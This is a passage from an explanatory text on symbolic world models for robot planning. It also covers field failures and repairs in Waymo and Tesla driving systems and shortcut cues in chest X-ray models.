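*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to propose the predicates. Each predicate is a short Python program that can read the robot's sensors or query the model about an image. For example, the program for "the robot is holding the block" returns false if the gripper is open. Otherwise, it crops the image to the gripper and the block and queries the model. Other predicates, such as "the block is on the plate, or on something that is on the plate", follow logically from existing ones.

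The robot starts with ready-made skills and almost empty operators, so its first plans usually fail. The system shows the vision-language model scenes where a skill worked and where it failed, and asks for predicates that tell them apart. It also asks what changed after a successful action. It then keeps a small set of predicates that predicts success and failure well. In one run of a coffee-making task, the robot began with 800 failed plans. After eight rounds it had no failed plans, and the system had kept 9 of the 46 proposed predicates.

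Even readable operators can contain a surface cue. In training tasks with one cup, the jug is always in the coffee machine before the robot pours. An older method treats everything that was true before every successful pour as a precondition, so it requires the jug to contain coffee and to be in the machine. With several cups, the robot therefore puts the jug back in the machine before each pour. This nearly doubles the length of the plan, and with enough cups the robot fails.

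Liang and colleagues choose preconditions by a score that amounts to

share of attempts classified correctly − α × number of conditions

where α is small. As an invented example, suppose that five pours succeeded and two failed because the jug in the machine was empty, and let α = 0.01. "The jug is in the machine" classifies only the five successes correctly and scores 0.70. Both conditions together classify all seven correctly and score 0.98. "The jug contains coffee" also classifies all seven correctly and scores 0.99, so the system chooses it. Without the two failures, the two single conditions would tie, just as the intended rule and the shortcut do in a neural network's training data.

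The method solved nearly all the test tasks in five simulated environments, although these tasks had more objects and harder goals than the training tasks. It did about as well as a planner with hand-written predicates and operators. All the skills were hand-coded, so the experiments tested only whether a robot can learn when to use a skill and did not test whether it can learn how to move.

*From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) also learns visual predicates and operators tied to particular skills, and tries some of its plans on real robots.

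### Effects that take time

Under the Hanoi operator, an action takes effect immediately and nothing else changes. Neither is true of a kettle, because the water keeps heating after the robot turns to something else. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) added processes with delays. Each process has a condition that starts it, conditions that must stay true while it runs, an effect, and a range of likely delays. For example, a jug left under a running tap will be full after some time. The planner can use that time for another action or wait.

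A language model proposes possible rules for each process, and the system keeps the one that best balances simplicity with fit to the recorded events. Without the proposals, the system could face as many as 2⁵⁰ possible conditions for a single process. It also has to check the proposals against experience, because the language model's guesses are less reliable in unusual environments.

After one or two demonstrations and at most three rounds of practice, the system solved nearly all test tasks in three simulated environments and over 80 per cent in two others. The form of the rules mattered as much as the predicates they used. VisualPredicator struggled in these environments even when given all the necessary predicates, because its operators could not express what happened while the robot waited. A hand-written model with the same delay for every process solved almost no tasks.

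In one of the remaining failures, the system learned that water spills when nothing is under the tap, but not that it also spills when the jug there is already full. Anyone reading the rules could have noticed the missing case and added it.

### World models written as programs

A language model can also write the whole world model as a program. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), the language model writes Python code that predicts what each action will do and what reward it will bring, and it revises the code when a prediction fails.

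The program must also be optimistic, meaning that it leaves a planner some way to reach a reward. Suppose an agent has found a locked door. "The door never opens" and "a key opens the door" both explain everything the agent has seen, but only the second gives it something to try.

In simple grid worlds and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that consult a language model as they act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the lower computation to WorldCoder's finished program, which predicts outcomes without further calls to the language model. The agent can also edit its code to suit a new environment instead of learning from the beginning.

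However, one program for a whole world becomes hard to write as the world gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split it into hundreds of small programs. One might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left moves the player left at a certain speed. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that program *i* gives to an outcome and θᵢ its weight. The combined prediction is

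*p*(outcome) ∝ *p*₁^θ₁ × *p*₂^θ₂ × *p*₃^θ₃ × …

Suppose one program gives moving left a probability of 80 per cent, and standing still and moving right 10 per cent each. Another gives standing still 80 per cent and the other two 10 per cent each. With equal weights of 1, moving left and standing still each get 47 per cent. If the second program has often been wrong and its weight drops to 0.25, moving left gets 75 per cent and standing still 16. When the agent makes new observations, it writes more programs, adjusts the weights and deletes any program whose weight has become too small, so a faulty rule can disappear without anyone rewriting the others.

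Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on the Atari games *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and on altered versions with more objects or a new layout. PoE-World and WorldCoder each started from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and then practised for at most 3,000 steps. A *Pong* score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and a score of 100 in *Montezuma's Revenge* means the agent collected a key.

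| Agent | Pong | Pong, three balls | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned much faster than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, but it lost at Pong, and PPO overtook it there after more than a million steps. Its success in *Montezuma's Revenge* is more striking because the demonstration never earned any reward. However, in a separate count, the planner succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts at the original game and 4 of 9 at the altered one.

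These results also show that a longer program can describe a game better than a shorter one. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, WorldCoder produced fewer than 100 lines, which a person could read in a few minutes. But its program let the player fly around the map and included bullets that do not exist in the game. PoE-World's model had over 4,000 lines and represented platforms and ladders accurately. A person can read any one of its rules, but working out how hundreds of them combine takes much longer.

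### Larger worlds in 2026

More recent work applies programs to larger environments, many of them digital. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) surveys systems that model websites as state machines or turn a game's written rules into a simulator. Such models give the same result every time, and people can replay and check them. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) claims that neural models can only approximate these advantages. However, websites and board games suit this approach because people wrote their rules, and nobody has written rules for how a physical object such as a wet sponge behaves.

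*Code World Model* (2026) divides the work differently for an open visual world. A coding agent, a language model that writes and revises software, keeps the world's rules and current state in a program, and a learned video model turns that state into realistic images. The program therefore does not have to describe how everything looks, which is hard to express in rules. However, because the system starts from known facts, it avoids the robot's problem of working out those facts from images.

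### When perception gets the facts wrong

Even a planner that makes no reasoning errors can start from false facts. If a plan depends on 20 facts and the robot judges each correctly 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 20 right only 67 per cent of the time.

In one VisualPredicator environment, some blocks were too heavy to lift, and Liang and colleagues originally planned to make the heavy ones metal and the light ones wood. The vision-language model correctly proposed "is wood" and "is metal" as predicates but could not reliably tell which blocks they applied to. White and black blocks did not solve the problem either, so the researchers used green and red ones, a workaround that is not available to a household robot. They also had to supply the predicate for whether the jug was full, because the model judged it too inaccurately.

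PoE-World has a similar weakness. It receives a list of objects instead of the screen image, and the software that made the list was unreliable. Piriyakulkij and colleagues corrected it by hand for each game, which made testing on the full set of Atari games impractical.

Several partial remedies exist. VisualPredicator gives the vision-language model the previous image and action as well as the current image, so that the model can still tell whether the robot is holding a jug when the arm hides the handle. VisualPredicator can also drop an unreliable predicate and try a different wording. Liang and colleagues suggest storing a probability for each fact, and they expect better accuracy on real photographs than on crude simulated images. A planner that used these probabilities could look again before taking a risky action, but it would have to consider many more possible situations.

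### Missing predicates and the cost of writing them

A planner cannot account for anything its model leaves out. If no predicate describes whether a mug's handle is greasy, the planner treats greasy and clean mugs alike. A VLA receives the whole image and could learn to grip a greasy mug differently without anyone naming the property. Cohen and colleagues describe this flexibility as the main attraction of end-to-end methods.

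VisualPredicator responds to a failure by inventing a predicate. This works only if the failure happens during training and the vision-language model proposes the right property. Failed plans do no physical damage in simulation, but 800 of them in a real kitchen could break many objects.

Even a complete vocabulary can be hard to plan with. Thirty objects form 870 ordered pairs, so ten two-object predicates give 8,700 possible facts. Planners reduce this number by ignoring irrelevant objects and deriving some facts from others, but someone or something must decide which objects are irrelevant. Jang's example of making toast shows the same problem with hand-written rules, which always need more exceptions.

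In *Learning for Long-Horizon Planning via Neuro-Symbolic Abductive Imitation*, Shao, Hao and colleagues (2024) raise the further objection that errors build up over a long task when a robot plans with learned operators. They instead combine symbolic reasoning with policies learned by imitation. Another response is to check the facts after each action and plan again. This stops an early mistake from spoiling later steps, but does not help if the robot misjudges the same fact each time.

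Language models can reduce how much of the task model people have to write by hand. In *Neuro-symbolic Hierarchical Learning for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, a 2026 method, a language model turns an ordinary description of a task into PDDL and proposes a plan. A solver checks the plan for errors, and the language model revises it until it passes. The system then trains the low-level policies together with the conditions for switching between them, so that the plan and the movements fit each other. But the solver can only prove that the plan agrees with the PDDL model. If that model omits the fact that a full jug overflows, a plan that overfills the jug can still pass the check.

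### Joining a planner to a VLA

Combining a planner that chooses each step with a VLA that carries it out could in principle give a robot both explicit rules and flexible movement. In the Hanoi experiment, however, the planner-guided π0 did worse than the version given a single command. π0's developers had found that dividing long tasks into steps improved its performance, so Duggan and colleagues had not expected this result. They suggest that the varied training recordings for each short command made the planner-guided version's movements less precise, while the single-command version partly memorised the whole game.

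ENAP's state machine, by contrast, improved the results of the VLA FLOWER on a five-step task. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly why one combination worked and the other did not, but the single-move results suggest that the policy must carry out individual moves reliably. A policy that completes only 59.6 per cent of its moves will rarely finish a long plan, however good the plan is.

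The VLA also has to follow a command when the scene suggests a different action. The planner-guided π0 failed to do this with four blocks. A developer can test for this before adding a planner by giving the robot single commands in scenes where its training favours another action.

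## The record of systems in use

Learned models are now used to drive cars on public roads and read X-rays in hospitals, and their failures and repairs leave a record. Field data cannot isolate the cause of a failure as an experiment can, because nobody changes one feature while holding everything else constant. A car that runs a red light may have failed to detect the light, or detected it and gone anyway. The weather, the sensors, the map and an inattentive driver may all have contributed. But field data also reveal faults that no researcher was looking for and show what a repair involves.

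### How Tesla and Waymo build their systems

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the company scrapped the system's older code a couple of years ago and moved to an end-to-end design. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Tesla had used explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but that it was very difficult to write human values down as code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that a network can learn subtle value judgments from real driving. A driver makes such a judgment when edging over the centre line to give a cyclist room. Elluswamy therefore accepts part of Penkov's complaint, that the learned system is harder to inspect, but thinks the benefits outweigh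 this drawback.

Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between a staged pipeline and a single network. One component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar. Another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. The components exchange learned lists of numbers, and training can adjust all the components together, as in an end-to-end system. The model also outputs explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which other software can check.

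A separate layer, itself partly learned, then checks each proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as a backstop that applies physical limits and traffic laws. The learned numbers bypass the explicit list of objects, so the list doesn't necessarily explain the car's decisions. Some concept bottleneck models have the same problem.

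Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale where it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). This is a company's judgment of its rivals' approach, and the approaches differ less than his statement suggests. Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models because the modules became impossible to maintain, and Tesla has a named system for detecting poor visibility in addition to the network that drives.

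### A fault around school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the flashing ends. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

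The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. It had caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Using the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path.

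Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus with its stop arm out. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to make an urgent software change, and it finished installing the change on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records an outside investigation, prompted by media reports, that had begun by 17 October.

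This failure came from an interaction between two parts of the system and does not look like the result of a surface cue picked up from the training data. "Do not block a bus" is a reasonable rule that anyone can read, but it became dangerous when another part began supplying different predictions. Having named parts made the fault easy to explain once engineers had found it, but a change to one part still affected another. The separate checks that Waymo describes did not prevent the fault either, at least in the known cases.

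After the update, the system no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. This resembles a new priority between two rules, but Waymo did not disclose whether its engineers wrote a rule or retrained a model. The release also made other changes to the cars' behavior around school buses, so a later improvement would not show which change was responsible.

Cars kept passing school buses, and the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case, in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.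 Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

Because the car's question was in words, investigators could see that the decision went wrong when a person gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it. The recall addressed a different fault, so comparing how many buses the cars passed before and after the update would mix the two causes.

Austin's school district complained, in a letter quoted by Government Technology, that Waymo's updates were not working as intended or arriving as quickly as required. The district eventually documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made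 significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### A faster repair that leaves the driving unchanged

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but responded wrongly, slowing down and then driving in.

Waymo restricted its cars the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely, according to the company's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. When Waymo filed the report in early May, it was still developing the final remedy.

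An engineer can make this kind of repair without understanding the network, just as they can keep a robot arm from lifting a cup too high by setting a fixed limit on its movements. The restriction works only if someone can predict where the hazard will occur. A car that met unexpected flood water on an open road could still have driven into it.

Waymo routinely improves its driving model by retraining it on data, not by editing rules or individual weights. A learned critic searches the recordings for poor driving. The company generates better actions for those situations, trains the driving model on them, tests the result in simulation and releases it after a safety review. Like DAgger, this method collects corrections in situations that the policy itself reaches. But the critic, the simulator and the driving model all derive from the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots.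 If the underlying model cannot recognise some hazard, the critic may not flag a car that ignores it. In the school-bus cases, citations and video from the buses' cameras provided evidence that did not depend on Waymo's model.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

The best-documented FSD failure involves poor visibility. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone, and it installed a system meant to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In further crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never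 detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the regulator in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla later concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When the agency upgraded its investigation in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

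The kind of repair is not public. NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, how often the detector raised false alarms or missed a problem, and where Tesla had set its threshold. These questions suit a trained classifier, which engineers can change by adding data, retraining or moving the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more cases of poor visibility but also produce more needless warnings, and NHTSA asked about that trade-off too. It also asked about a separate change in how the system uses the cameras' raw light measurements. Tesla has presented that change as a way to eliminate the effects of glare.

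The evidence so far does not show that end-to-end learning caused these crashes. If glare hides a car from every camera, no software can find it in the images, and a staged pipeline with the same cameras might fail too. Radar might have detected the vehicle. The regulator has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on vision alone.

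A second investigation concerns behaviour that is harder to attribute to the sensors. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports of cars that ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or broke other traffic laws, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the agency thought the fault might be repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since acted to address the issue there, but did not describe how.

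Because the failure is repeatable, Tesla could test possible causes by driving the same approach with one signal covered, or by replaying it in simulation with the lights moved. If the car was responding to the light for another lane, for example, covering that light should stop the failure. With a fix for this intersection alone, such as a note in a map, the car could still make the same mistake wherever the lights have a similar layout.

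In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash showing how the system had classified the signals and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, and what the system planned to do. Even inspecting an end-to-end system thus begins with asking for named intermediate steps. FSD displays some of these steps to the driver, but correctly showing a red light on the screen would not prove that the driving network had used that information, just as a successful probe would not.

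Waymo has published a cause for its school-bus fault, but Tesla has not published one for its cars running red lights. This is only weak evidence about how easy each system is to inspect, because Waymo was filing a recall while Tesla was responding to an open investigation. Tesla's engineers may know more than the company has published.

### Why crash rates do not settle the question

Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers in the places where it operates. If this is right, a system with large learned components can be very safe in use. Comparing Waymo with Tesla does not show that Waymo's explicit parts made it safe, because the two differ in much more than architecture.

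| | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| Maps | Some map data, with a role the regulator has asked Tesla to explain | Detailed maps as a regular input |
| Supervision | A driver who must watch and intervene | No driver; remote staff answer questions |
| Operating area | Wide range of roads | Approved areas and conditions |

Human supervision alone can give the more error-prone of two systems the lower crash rate. As an invented example, suppose that one system makes ten dangerous errors per million miles and its drivers catch 95 per cent of them, while another makes one dangerous error per million miles with nobody there to catch it. If every uncaught error causes a crash, the first system has 0.5 crashes per million miles and the second has one, even though the first makes ten times as many errors. The first system's crash rate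 rises if its drivers stop paying attention.

Even the crash counts are uncertain. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

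Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that Waymo could not be compared statistically with another system because there were no comparable safety measures. By then, Tesla had driven 7,000 miles without a driver, and Waymo about 100 million. At a rate of one serious crash per million miles, the expected number of serious crashes in 7,000 miles is 0.007, so driving that far without one would be almost no evidence of safety.

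A fair test of the architecture would put two designs in identical cars, with the same sensors, maps and routes, and remove one component at a time. Medical imaging has come closer to this because researchers can run the same network on images from different hospitals.

### Hospital markings in X-ray models

In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia using about 158,000 chest X-rays from three US sources. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

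About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital would have scored about 0.86 on the combined test set. A network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the images, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

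The researchers tested whether the difference in disease rates mattered by varying it in subsets of the images. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the ordinary test, which used images from the original hospitals. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the shortcut raised the network's score on the ordinary test but not in Indiana.

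DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found the same problem in 2021 in networks that detected Covid-19 from X-rays. Researchers had typically taken the positive images from some collections and the negative ones from others, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the same collections but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted text markings and the edges of the picture as well as the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image generator to alter X-rays so that the network would change its answer, and the generator altered the markings and the position of the shoulders.

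### Approved software and how it changes

Those were research models, and products used in hospitals may not share their faults. Evidence about the products is harder to interpret. In 2025, Windecker and colleagues reviewed 903 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised, most of them for radiology. They found reports of clinical performance studies for 505, while the summaries for about a quarter of the 903 stated that no such study had been done. Without a study, a hospital has little basis for ruling out that a device uses a shortcut, though the device may not use one.

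Tests of general-purpose models provide more direct recent evidence. In 2025, Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested leading models on medical questions that came with pictures. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the pictures. Background knowledge may make it reasonable to guess the answer to some questions, but a high score on such a test cannot show that a model reads images well. The models tested were not authorised diagnostic devices.

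An authorised device does not usually keep learning from new patients' data. The manufacturer ordinarily needs the FDA's permission again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, it can instead get advance approval for a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the data and tests that will govern them, and their possible risks. The manufacturer can then retrain the model within the plan's limits without a new application for each version.

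This procedure treats the model largely as a whole. The manufacturer must show that the new version passes the agreed tests, but not which weights changed or what they represent. The procedure's value therefore depends on whether those tests distinguish detecting disease from detecting the cues that accompany it. If the Zech network were retested only on images from its two original hospitals, a version that relied more heavily on the hospital markings would pass.

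### Which shortcuts outside tests can find

Testing a model at another hospital reveals its reliance on cues that vary between hospitals, such as the style of a marker, but can miss cues that are the same everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues drew this conclusion and argued that external testing is not enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease.

Patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken lying down. Suppose that in every hospital, 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of those without it are lying down. A model that detects only posture will then have an AUC of 0.8 at every site, which could be mistaken for a moderate ability to detect pneumonia that generalises well. When the model is tested only on patients who are lying down, its AUC falls to 0.5. A tester can make this comparison without inspecting the model's weights, but someone first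 has to suspect that the model relies on posture.

Inspecting a model can suggest which cues it might be relying on, as the image generator did in the Covid study. That suspicion can still be tested without looking inside the model, by covering a marker, comparing patients in the same position, or replaying a junction with one traffic light missing. For driving, the replayed traffic has to respond to the car. Waymo found that recorded traffic, which does not react to its car, was not realistic enough to test the car's decisions.

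Outside tests can also put an upper limit on the estimated rate of a known failure, but that limit may still allow many failures across a large fleet. A car that wrongly passed three in every thousand stopped buses would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 test encounters without a mistake. If each of the 2,895 Waymo cars in the regulator's latest inquiry met one stopped bus per school day, that rate would produce nearly nine violations a day. The calculation also assumes that the test encounters resemble real ones, including in the quality of the answers from remote staff.
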